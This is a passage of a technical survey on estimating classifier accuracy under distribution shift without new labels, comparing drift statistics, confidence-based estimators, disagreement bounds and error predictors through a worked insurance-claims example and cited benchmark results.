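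The method recreates both the data fault and the change in population on old data with known labels. Suppose a fault has removed the customer's age from 60% of this week's records. The operator removes it from a random 60% of the old records and fills the gaps as the live system does. The operator then weights the old records so that the unaffected fields match this week's population, runs the model and compares its answers with the labels. Running the model again with the ages restored shows how much performance would be recovered by fixing the fault.

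On twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, this method estimated accuracy with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. However, assuming no change was slightly more accurate for estimating the F1 of a loan-default model.

Leest and colleagues also simulated twelve weeks of the music service with five faults. In week 6, a fault removed many users' profile data, but repairing it would have helped little. An incorrect mapping of payment methods affected performance more. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that coincided with a near doubling of the cancellation rate. The main experiments assume that engineers have already identified every fault, and the estimates became less accurate when they had not.

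### Weighting drift by its relevance to the model

A feature attribution measures how much an input field raised or lowered the model's output in a particular case. Some operators monitor attributions instead of the input fields, so that they flag drift only if it affects the model. According to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI both offer attribution monitoring as an indicator of possible degradation.

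Shapley values, a common form of attribution, average a field's contribution over the sets of other fields it could be added to. In a linear model with independent fields, the attribution of field i is aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where aᵢ is its coefficient, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its mean. If the coefficient is zero, the attribution is always zero, so the rise in app claims would not trigger an alarm.

Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanation Shift* that attributions indicate performance changes better than input drift does. In one test, they trained a model on two independent fields and then introduced a correlation of 0.2 between them. With 50,000 cases, KS tests found no significant change in either field alone but a highly significant change in the attributions of both. However, the relation between the fields and the target stayed the same, and the test did not compare the model's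 errors, so it shows that attributions are sensitive to a change in the inputs but not whether they indicate a decline in performance.

One example of concept shift keeps the inputs the same and compares a model trained on the old labels with one trained on the new labels. An operator without new labels could not train the second model, and the deployed model's attributions would not change. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) makes a claim that is easier to defend, which is greater sensitivity to changes in model behaviour. But a model's behaviour also changes when it receives more easy cases, which raise its accuracy.

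Ignoring fields that the model does not use can hide a useful warning. If the insurer trained its classifier when only one version of the policy terms existed, the classifier could not have learned to use the version number, so that field's attribution would be zero. Attribution monitoring would miss the switch to new terms, but PSI on the version number would detect it.

### Where drift statistics are useful

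Drift statistics are good at finding broken data feeds. If the share of claims with an empty amount field rises from 1% to 50%, PSI for empty against filled fields is 2.25, and the insurer can detect this on the same day. Engineers can confirm the fault by inspecting the software, without waiting for labels.

Drift can also help operators decide which cases to label. In the three-band example, the low band accounts for 79% of PSI, so it is a sensible place to look first. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to trigger labelling where labels are expensive, and updating audit samples when the population changes. Suppose the insurer checks 90 typed and 10 handwritten claims each week to match the old proportions. If the handwritten share rises to 35%, the audit will still show an accuracy of about 90% instead of 85%. By monitoring that share, the insurer can see when to change the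 sample or reweight its results. It should also label some claims in weeks without an alarm, to catch concept shifts.

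## How is accuracy estimated from a model's own confidence?

Several methods use the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its answers to estimate its accuracy, which drift statistics do not estimate. They differ in how they correct probabilities that are too high or too low, and in what they assume has stayed the same since the reference window.

### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the mean of the stated confidence S over the n cases of the current period:

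estimated accuracy = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

This estimate is unbiased if confidence is calibrated on the current cases. Calibration means that among cases with confidence s, a share s is right, so averaging confidence over all cases gives the overall accuracy. The estimate for the insurer's reference week is 90%. If a later week had 3,000 claims at 98% confidence, 3,000 at 90% and 4,000 at 70%, the estimate would fall to 84.4%, with no new labels needed to calculate it.

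Kivimäki and colleagues also derive a range for the estimate. They treat each answer as an independent coin toss that comes up right with probability S, and calculate the distribution of the number of right answers. For the reference week, the 95% range is 0.55 points either side of 90%. For 500 claims in the same proportions, it is about 2.5 points either side. The range accounts for chance but not for poor calibration, so it would be just as narrow after the new policy terms, when average confidence is 5 points too high.

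The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy is never larger than its expected calibration error (ECE). The gap may be much smaller, because overconfidence in one group of cases can cancel underconfidence in another. To use this limit, the operator needs the ECE on current cases, and calculating that requires labels.

Calibration can also fail when P(Y|X) has not changed. The insurer's classifier is less accurate on handwritten claims than on typed ones. If it gave every claim 90% confidence, it would be calibrated when 10% of claims were handwritten. If that share rose to 35%, accuracy would fall to 85% but average confidence would stay at 90%.

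*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki et al., 2025) deals with this by adapting the calibration to the new inputs. In the handwriting example, the insurer could weight its old labelled claims so that handwritten ones made up 35% of the total weight, and would find that a stated confidence of 90% now corresponds to 85% accuracy. The method works only under covariate shift.

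Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that a neural network's average confidence tends to overestimate its accuracy under shift, because detectors then often assign high confidence to the wrong class.

### Subtracting a known gap

If a model was already overconfident in the reference window, the operator can measure by how much and subtract it. The difference of confidences does this by starting from the known accuracy and adding the change in average confidence:

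estimated accuracy = old accuracy + (new average confidence − old average confidence)

Suppose a model had an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90% in the reference window. If its average confidence is now 92%, subtracting the same 5-point gap gives an estimated accuracy of 87%. For a model that was calibrated in the reference window, the gap is zero, so the estimate is its current average confidence.

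The method assumes that the gap stays the same. Subtracting the old gap gives a worse estimate than average confidence only if the new gap is less than half the old one or has the opposite sign. If the gap in the example shrank from 5 points to 4, accuracy would be 88%, so the difference of confidences would be wrong by 1 point and average confidence by 4. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that the method does harm if an overconfident model becomes underconfident, or the reverse, but their claim that it also does harm whenever the gap shrinks is too broad.

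An earlier version of the method does not assume a constant gap. As Kivimäki and colleagues describe it, the operator creates artificially shifted copies of the old data and uses them to fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the change in confidence. Garg and colleagues tested such a regression on Living-17, an image benchmark whose classes are broad groups of animals. They fitted it on kinds of animal in the model's training data and applied it to kinds that were not. The regression reduced the average estimation error from 24.4 points to 13.3, still far too large for a tolerance of 2 points.

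### Counting cases below a threshold

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the order of the confidence scores instead of their average. On labelled reference data, the operator finds the threshold t for which the share of cases with confidence below t equals the model's error rate. The share of new cases with confidence below t is then the estimated error rate on the new data.

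In the insurer's reference week, 10% of answers were wrong and 10% of claims had a confidence below 0.62, so the threshold is 0.62. (The 2,000 claims in the 70% group had confidences averaging 70%, and half of them were below 0.62.) If 18% of claims fall below the threshold this week, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

ATC gives the correct accuracy even if some claims below the threshold are right, as long as the same number above it are wrong. Suppose the 1,000 reference claims below 0.62 had an average confidence of 56%, so that 560 were right and 440 were wrong. The remaining 560 of the 1,000 wrong answers were then above the threshold, matching the 560 right answers below it.

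This balance can fail even if the model remains perfectly calibrated. Suppose average confidence on each side of the threshold is the same as before. Of the 1,800 claims now below the threshold, 1,008 are right, but only about 510 of the claims above it are wrong. True accuracy is 87%, which average confidence estimates correctly, but the ATC estimate of 82% is 5 points too low. Kivimäki and colleagues found the same bias in simulated data with calibrated confidence. As they shifted the data and accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%, the estimates from average confidence were right on average, while ATC's were increasingly too low. If a network became overconfident, though, this bias could bring ATC's estimate closer to the true accuracy.

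ATC also fails to detect the effect of the new policy terms on flooded cellars, which change the labels but not the confidence. Exactly 10% of claims still have confidence below 0.62, so the estimate stays at 90% although accuracy is 85%. The difference of confidences also gives an estimate of 90%, because confidence has not changed.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC mostly on image classifiers, after applying temperature scaling. This method divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, fitted on reference labels, to make its confidence more realistic. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points. The version of ATC shown uses entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the classes, instead of the highest class probability. With two classes, as in the insurer's case, both versions rank the cases in the same order and give the same estimate.

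| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificially corrupted images | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

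ATC had the lowest error in every row, but its error was large when a class contained subtypes missing from the model's training data.

Later work found that its advantage depends on the data. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, measured how closely 12 label-free metrics followed true accuracy across shifted image datasets. ATC and the difference of confidences did well on two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-C, but less well on two others for some types of network. The best metrics generally also measured how evenly predictions were spread over the classes, which helps because a model under shift may confidently assign too many cases to a few classes.

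Zang and colleagues estimate the loss of accuracy from a similar signal, the distance between the detector's current output probabilities and the class shares in its training data. On measured radar data, this was more accurate than average confidence and other label-free methods. But a change in the class mix would also increase the distance. If the share of invalid claims doubled and a perfect classifier identified all of them, its estimated accuracy would still fall.

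### Estimating precision and recall

The insurer may need to know more than accuracy, because rejecting a valid claim and paying an invalid one have different costs. Precision is the share of claims marked invalid that really are invalid, and recall is the share of invalid claims that the classifier marks invalid. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) estimates both with confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE).

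CBPE uses the probability p that a claim is invalid, whatever the classifier's answer. Adding up p over a group of claims gives the expected number of invalid claims in it, so the insurer can estimate the confusion matrix, which counts the claims in each of the four combinations of answer and truth. In the reference week, the classifier marked 1,800 claims as invalid, with an average p of 77.8%, and 8,200 as valid, with an average p of 7.3%. Suppose that in a later week it marks 2,500 as invalid, with an average p of 72%, and 7,500 as valid, with an average p of 10%.

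| Truth and answer | Estimate | Reference week | Later week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, marked invalid | Sum of p over claims marked invalid | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| Valid, marked invalid | Sum of 1 − p over claims marked invalid | 400 | 700 |
| Invalid, marked valid | Sum of p over claims marked valid | 600 | 750 |
| Valid, marked valid | Sum of 1 − p over claims marked valid | 7,600 | 6,750 |

Estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5% and precision from 77.8% to 72%. Recall stays at about 70%, so the classifier finds about the same share of invalid claims, but it marks an additional 300 valid claims as invalid.

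Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight public tabular datasets, each with one test set from the original population and one from a shifted population. The table compares CBPE's average error in estimating accuracy after the shift with the error from assuming that accuracy had not changed.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | CBPE error (points) | Error if assuming no change (points) |
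|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 94.2% | 58.6% | 31.6 | 35.6 |
| College Scorecard | 95.7% | 87.9% | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Food Stamps | 84.9% | 82.6% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Hospital Readmission | 66.6% | 62.5% | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Hypertension | 67.0% | 60.4% | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Income | 83.1% | 81.3% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.2% | 0.1 | 1.1 |

CBPE was more accurate on all eight datasets, but on Hypertension and Income it was hardly better than assuming no change. On ASSISTments, which records pupils' answers in an online tutoring system, it estimated an accuracy of about 90%. An operator with a tolerance of 2 points would have received an alarm, but for a drop of 4 points instead of the actual 36. These errors are averages over 1,000 samples of 500 cases, in which overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, so the estimate for a single week could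 be further off.

The College Scorecard result was partly luck. The model's calibration error was 3.5 points, but overconfidence and underconfidence almost cancelled out in the accuracy estimate. They did not in the precision estimate, which was 2.8 points off.

### Calibrating each class separately

A single correction for all answers can leave a rare class badly calibrated. In the insurer's reference week, 92.7% of "valid" answers and 77.8% of "invalid" answers were right. A classifier that gave every answer a confidence of 90% would have the correct average confidence but would be too confident in its "invalid" answers.

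Suppose the share of invalid claims doubles to 40% through label shift. The classifier now marks 3,100 claims as invalid, and its average confidence is still 90%. With separate confidences for "valid" and "invalid" answers, the estimate is 0.69 × 92.7% + 0.31 × 77.8% = 88.1%. This is closer to the true accuracy of 85% but still too high, because valid claims have become rarer and a "valid" answer is now right only 82.6% of the time.

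*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* presents MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction for each predicted class. Its version of ATC, for example, has a threshold for each class. MOVAL also combines several confidence scores, including the highest class probability, the entropy and an "energy" score computed from the network's raw outputs. The final estimate averages the calibrated probabilities from three methods, which vary by task and metric.

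The evaluation covered six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Three tasks involved classifying images, including images of skin lesions, and three involved segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or lesion on a scan. The table gives the average estimation errors, in percentage points, reported in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*.

| Estimated metric | Best existing method | MOVAL | Reduction |
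|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, classification | 4.86 | 3.09 | 36% |
| F1, classification | 20.63 | 14.81 | 28% |
| Precision, classification | 27.32 | 24.10 | 12% |
| F1, 2D segmentation | 7.05 | 3.44 | 51% |
| F1, 3D segmentation | 16.13 | 7.74 | 52% |

MOVAL was the most accurate method in 7 of 11 combinations of task type and metric. For recall in 2D segmentation, it did no better than the best existing method, and both had an error of about 3.1 points. Its precision estimates for classification were off by 24 points on average, which is too large an error for most decisions. The paper advises against relying on MOVAL alone where precision matters most.

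MOVAL targets changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner or imaging protocol, where the relation between image and diagnosis stays largely the same. According to the paper, users should check that the patient population and the labelling rules have not changed. A hospital that adopted a new definition of a disease would violate this condition, as the insurer did when it changed its policy terms.

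### Matching each period to the last

The methods above compare the current period directly with the reference window. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) instead follows the data from one period to the next. Its method estimates the missing labels and compares them with the model's answers, without using the model's confidence.

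At first, only cases in the reference window have labels. The method uses optimal transport to match each week-1 case to similar reference cases and gives it their labels. If the matches have different labels, the case gets a probability for each label. The method then repeats this, matching week 2 to week 1, week 3 to week 2, and so on.

The method assumes gradual change, meaning that the inputs move only a little between periods and that similar cases in consecutive periods have similar labels. If εᵢ is the distance that the inputs move in step i, and Lᵢ limits how much the labels can differ between cases a given distance apart, the error of the estimate after t steps is at most

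L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + … + Lₜεₜ

The possible error therefore accumulates. If each week added up to 0.5 points, the estimate could be off by 10 points after 20 weeks.

Under this assumption, the method can track some changes in P(Y|X) that confidence misses. Koebler and colleagues trained a small neural network to separate two crescent-shaped classes, then rotated the data 2 degrees at a time for 100 steps, so that examples of one class gradually moved into areas that had belonged to the other. Averaged over the steps, the accuracy estimates from ATC were off by 37 percentage points, and those from average confidence by 35. The error was 23 points when the method matched each step directly to the original data, and 10 when it matched each step to the previous one. On another synthetic dataset, however, the step-by-step error was still about 30 points.

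The method therefore also measures its own uncertainty, which is high when a case's matches have conflicting labels. When the average uncertainty passes a threshold, the method requests true labels for the most uncertain cases. In the crescent experiment, each request covered half of the current cases, and ten requests reduced the error to about 2 points. Choosing cases at random required 23 requests to keep uncertainty below the threshold. For the insurer, one request would mean investigating 5,000 claims at once, without the usual 60-day wait.

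Koebler and colleagues also tested the methods on a real change over several decades. They trained a network to classify the gender of pupils in American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934, and monitored it on portraits from 1936 to 2013. Accuracy was almost constant until 1966, then fell sharply and partly recovered by 1996. Only the step-by-step method detected the fall, and it needed new labels to follow the recovery. They suggest that accuracy fell because male pupils' hairstyles around 1980 resembled female hairstyles of the 1930s.

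In a test with gradually distorted photographs, the step-by-step method had the lowest average error of the label-free methods, at 5.4 points compared with 6.6 for ATC. It was less accurate than another method on blurred and rotated images. It would fail entirely if the correct labels changed abruptly. When the insurer's policy terms changed, it would match each flooded-cellar claim to last week's identical forms and label it "valid". Because those forms all had the same label, it would not request new labels.

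### Does the confidence of language models hold up under shift?

Language models can give a confidence for each answer, but their calibration often carries over poorly to new tasks. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) that Khanmohammadi and colleagues found on new datasets was 0.148. At that level, an accuracy estimate based on average confidence could be off by up to 14.8 percentage points.

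In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) studied language models that act as safety classifiers, deciding whether to pass or block a chatbot's answer. They trained probes, small linear models applied to the classifier's internal activations, to estimate the probability that each decision violates the operator's written policy. If the probes are calibrated on current traffic, their average probability estimates the error rate, just as average confidence estimates accuracy. On held-out data similar to the training data, the expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.011 to 0.014.

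Separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" decisions worked better than one shared probe. A wrong "safe" decision lets harmful content through, while a wrong "unsafe" decision blocks something harmless. When the operator used the probes to correct decisions that were probably wrong, separate probes gave better agreement with the policy in all 60 comparisons. Adding a separate calibration for each type of decision changed average agreement by less than 0.03 points, so almost all of the gain came from the separate probes.

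Sandoval and Topcu then simulated a shift with ten categories of harmful content that they had left out of the probes' training. They increased each category's share of the traffic from 0% to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic. The monitor counted how often the probes' scores indicated a likely error, so it could miss a loss of accuracy that left these counts unchanged.

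After an alarm, the probes' probabilities may no longer be calibrated, so the operator labels a sample of the new traffic and refits them. Refitting with a limited number of labels restored the earlier standard, within a set tolerance, in 79 of 100 simulated shifts. The labels came from another language model, GPT-5-Nano, which applied the written policy and mostly agreed with human raters.

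## What do disagreeing models and trained error predictors add?

If two models give different answers to the same claim, at least one is wrong, regardless of their confidence. The average error rate of the two models is therefore at least half the rate at which they disagree, and operators can measure disagreement without labels. Turning this minimum into an estimate or an alarm requires assumptions about how often the models are wrong together. A trained error predictor instead learns from past labels where the main model fails.

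### When disagreement equals the error rate

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only the randomness in training. The share of unlabelled test cases on which the two versions disagreed was close to their error rate.

Suppose the insurer trains its classifier many times in this way, and for one group of claims 80% of the versions answer "valid" and 20% answer "invalid". Two versions picked at random disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these claims. If 80% of the claims really are valid, a single version is also wrong on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them.

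In general, let pₖ be the share of versions that choose class k for a given input. Then

disagreement = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

error = 1 − Σₖ pₖ · P(Y = k)

The disagreement rate and the error rate are equal if the votes are calibrated, meaning that P(Y = k) = pₖ, where P(Y = k) is the share of class k among inputs that receive the same votes. If only 60% of the claims in the group were valid, the versions would still disagree on 32% of them, but the error rate would be 44%.

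Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an operator most needs the estimate.

The condition is simpler with two classes, because two models then disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If both have error rate e and both are wrong on a share c of cases, they disagree on 2e − 2c of cases. Disagreement equals the error rate only if c is half of e, meaning that the models share half of their errors. With an error rate of 10% and independent errors, c would be 1% and disagreement 18%. If the models made all their errors on the same cases, disagreement would be zero.

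### Agreement-on-the-line

Another method uses agreement between models without assuming that disagreement equals error. On many benchmarks, plotting many models' accuracy on old data against their accuracy on new data gives points close to a straight line. Drawing this line requires labels for the new data. But *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Operators can draw this second line without labels.

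Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 88% of old cases and 80% of new ones, and another pair on 92% and 86%. The line through these points is

new = 1.5 × old − 52

A network with an old accuracy of 90% would then have an estimated new accuracy of 83%. The operator needs several networks to draw the line, and can check whether further pairs of networks fall on it. This checks only agreement, and accuracy might not follow the same line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) names two datasets on which accuracy does not follow a line: Camelyon17, which contains images of lymph node tissue from different hospitals, and SearchQA, a set of questions and answers.

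*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. The correlation for agreement-on-the-line exceeded 0.7 on 20 datasets, more than for any other method, while the correlation for average thresholded confidence (ATC) did so on 19.

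| Dataset | What changed | Rank correlation for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New images collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.991 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.508 |
| CelebA | Only blond men in the test set | 0.162 |
| CheXpert | Only ill women in the test set | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.637 |

On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, the models that the method scored highest tended to be the least accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that models become overconfident on certain subgroups. For example, most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so models trained to recognise blond hair learn to associate it with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. When Yu and colleagues split another dataset by class, which created subgroups without such a misleading association, the correlation for agreement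 was between 0.68 and 0.92.

These correlations measure how well a method ranks different models on one dataset. An insurer with one classifier has the harder task of determining whether its accuracy has fallen by more than 2 points.

### A worst-case bound from a trained critic

Instead of relying on the models that happen to be available, Dis² trains a second model, called a critic, to disagree as much as possible. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the disagreement discrepancy between classifier f and critic h as

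Δ(f, h) = disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data

If h always gave the true label, disagreeing with it would be the same as making an error, so Δ would be exactly the rise in the error rate. The operator does not have the new labels, but can look for a critic with an even larger Δ:

1. Record the classifier's answers on old and new inputs.
2. Train the critic to give the same answers on the old inputs and different answers on the new ones. The critic is a linear model that receives either the network's internal features or its raw outputs.
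3. Measure Δ on cases that were not part of the critic's training.
4. Add Δ and a margin for chance to the old error rate.

With n old cases and m new ones, the bound is

new error ≤ old error + Δ(f, h) + √[(n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm)]

where δ is the accepted probability that chance makes the bound fail. Suppose the critic disagrees with the insurer's classifier on 2% of old claims and 9% of new ones, so Δ is 7 points. With 10,000 claims from each period and δ = 0.01, the margin is 3.4 points. The error rate is then at most 10 + 7 + 3.4 = 20.4%. Even if Δ were zero, the insurer would need about 29,000 claims from each period to bring the margin down to its tolerance of 2 points.

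The bound assumes that the critic's Δ is at least as large as the Δ of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this plausible because the critic is trained to make the classifier look bad, while the true labels are not chosen for that purpose. They also point out that, apart from the margin for chance, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The bound is therefore no more certain than the assumption, but the mathematics puts the assumption in a form that an operator can judge.

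It is likely to fail, for example, with domain-adversarial training, which penalises a network if its features reveal whether an input is old or new. A critic that uses these features can hardly treat new inputs differently from old ones, so its Δ stays small even if the error rate rises.

### Limiting the critic to new kinds of input

Dis² can be very pessimistic if old and new inputs overlap. Suppose a type of claim rises from 30% to 40% of the total. A critic that disagrees with the classifier on all of these claims adds 10 points to Δ, even though the insurer has many old labels showing that the classifier is accurate on them.

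*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) reduces this effect by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The critic's training then weights each new case by its estimated probability of being new. For the claims in the example, this probability is 40/(30 + 40) = 57%, so the incentive to disagree on them falls from 40 to 23. This is less than the incentive of 30 to agree, so the critic agrees. ODD assumes that the monitored classifier's errors have not increased where old and new inputs overlap.

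The table gives Mishra and Liu's results on image datasets and one set of online comments. The error is the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. A bound holds if the true accuracy is at least as high as the estimate.

| Method | Error, ordinary training | Bounds that held | Error, domain-adversarial training | Bounds that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 | 28.6% | 8.3 | 20.0% |
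| Dis², internal features | 28.4 | 100% | 18.9 | 100% |
| Dis², raw outputs | 15.3 | 98.9% | 8.8 | 75.0% |
| ODD, internal features | 25.4 | 98.9% | 16.6 | 93.3% |
| ODD, raw outputs | 11.9 | 93.4% | 7.4 | 73.3% |

With ordinary training and raw outputs, ODD was 3.4 points closer to the true accuracy than Dis², but its bounds failed in 6.6% of cases, compared with 1.1% for Dis². Both methods used δ = 0.01, so at most about 1% should have failed. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimates the overlap. ATC was more accurate on average than either method, but overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases. An operator who must avoid deploying a bad model might prefer Dis², but an average gap of 15 points is too large for a weekly check with a tolerance of 2 points.

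Disagreement is hard to maximise directly, so Dis² trains the critic by minimising a smoother loss function. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with more than two classes, minimising this loss can miss the critic with the largest Δ, even with unlimited data. The bound may then be too low. According to the paper, the loss used in ODD has the same flaw.

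The proposed loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's answer. In tests on 130 combinations of shift and model, it gave the largest Δ in almost 80% of cases. But for small values of δ, the bounds failed more often than δ allows. For two classes, as in the insurer's case, the old and new losses are equivalent.

### An alarm for harmful shifts only

D3M uses disagreement to raise an alarm instead of bounding the error rate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed it to stay silent when the inputs change without making the model worse. It has three stages:

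1. **Training.** The last layer of the network produces a probability distribution over its outputs instead of fixed values. The deployed model uses the average prediction, but the operator can also draw alternative sets of predictions.
2. **Calibration.** The operator draws many small samples of old inputs. For each sample, D3M generates alternative predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model.
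3. **Monitoring.** D3M calculates the same maximum for a sample of new inputs, and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values.

With that threshold, the false-alarm rate is about 10% as long as the inputs have not changed. Detectron, an earlier method, needs the training data to fine-tune new models to disagree. D3M does not need the training data or any further training once the model is in use, which helps hospitals that cannot keep patient records alongside a deployed model.

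Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version with two classes and an unchanged relation between inputs and labels. Among all models that do well on the old data, this version finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. They call a shift deteriorating if at least one of these models disagrees with the deployed model more often on new data than on old. If no such model exists, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, given enough training data. If the maximum disagreement is higher on new data, the monitor detects the shift with high probability once it has enough cases.

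Some shifts fall between these two situations. Suppose one alternative model disagrees with the deployed model on 8% of old claims and 5% of new ones, while another disagrees on 1% of old claims and 6% of new ones. The shift counts as deteriorating because the second model disagrees more on new claims than on old ones, but the maximum disagreement rate falls from 8% to 6%. The probability of an alarm is then of the same order as the false-alarm rate, however many cases the monitor receives. Nguyen and colleagues show that this is less likely if the deployed model is accurate on the old data.

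Their definition of a deteriorating shift is also broader than a loss of accuracy, because when models disagree on the new data, the alternative model may be the one that is wrong. They state that the two are equivalent if disagreement rises by at least twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same set of inputs. But disagreement cannot rise by more than this distance, so the condition cannot hold once the inputs have changed. An alarm therefore shows that the old data leave the model's accuracy on new cases uncertain, but does not prove that accuracy has fallen.

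In the experiments, the threshold allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that each method detected. The last column gives results for a drift test that trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

| Data | New cases | D3M | Detectron | Drift test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% |
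| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected images | 10 | 40% | 37% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected images | 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Camelyon17, other hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% | 11% |
| Camelyon17, other hospitals | 50 | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron overall, but its results varied widely between training runs. On the heart disease data with 50 cases, the standard deviation of its detection rate was 33 percentage points.

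These tests contain only harmful shifts, so they do not show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. To test that, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then monitored it in half-year periods afterwards. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups, performance dropped clearly and every method detected the change. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts comes mainly from this one set of hospital records.

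*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that disagreement between models rose with most measures of shift size in its forecasting experiments, but the paper recommends using disagreement as a warning signal, not as a detector on its own.

### Setting the threshold of an error predictor

Amoukou and colleagues train their error predictor on half of a labelled calibration set and use the other half to choose two thresholds. One defines what counts as a high true error, and the other determines which predicted errors the monitor marks.

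For each pair of thresholds, power is the share of high errors that the predictor marks, and the false discovery proportion is the share of marked cases that are not high errors. The method discards every pair with a false discovery proportion of 20% or more and chooses the remaining pair with the highest power.

Suppose 200 of the insurer's 1,000 calibration claims have high errors, and the predictor marks 160 claims, 136 of them correctly. Its power is 68% (136 of 200), and its false discovery proportion is 15% (24 of 160). As a share of all calibration claims, it marks 13.6% correctly and 2.4% wrongly. If it later marks 25% of claims, the monitor subtracts the 2.4% from calibration and estimates that 22.6% of claims are correctly marked. The monitor raises an alarm if this estimate exceeds 13.6% by more than the tolerance and the margins for chance.

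Amoukou and colleagues compared the threshold monitor with a simpler one that tracks the average predicted error. They judged each monitor by whether it agreed with the same test using true errors. In 7,273 simulated shifts on four tabular datasets, the threshold monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts on average, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler monitor detected 67% on average, and 41% of its alarms were false.

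However, the two monitors defined harm differently. When both used true errors, the threshold test classified 2,971 of the shifts as harmful and the average-error test only 1,218. The number of high errors can rise without raising the average error, so an insurer that cares about the average could receive alarms about shifts within its tolerance.

Amoukou and colleagues tested both monitors on US census data, counting any increase in the model's error as harmful. They trained a model for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The threshold monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, while the simpler monitor detected 1%. Of the threshold monitor's alarms, 1.9% were false.

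The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the share of wrongly marked cases does not rise. That share rose in about half of the shifts, though usually by less than 1 percentage point. An operator could add an allowance for this, but would need labels to know how large it should be.

### Models that are wrong together

Models trained on the same data can learn the same mistakes. The table compares the insurer's classifier, A, with a second version, B, in the reference week and two later weeks. In one later week, new policy terms exclude the 500 claims for flooded cellars, but both versions still mark them as valid. In the other, only B gets worse.

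| Claims | Both right | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Both wrong | A's error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference week | 8,500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 10% | 10% |
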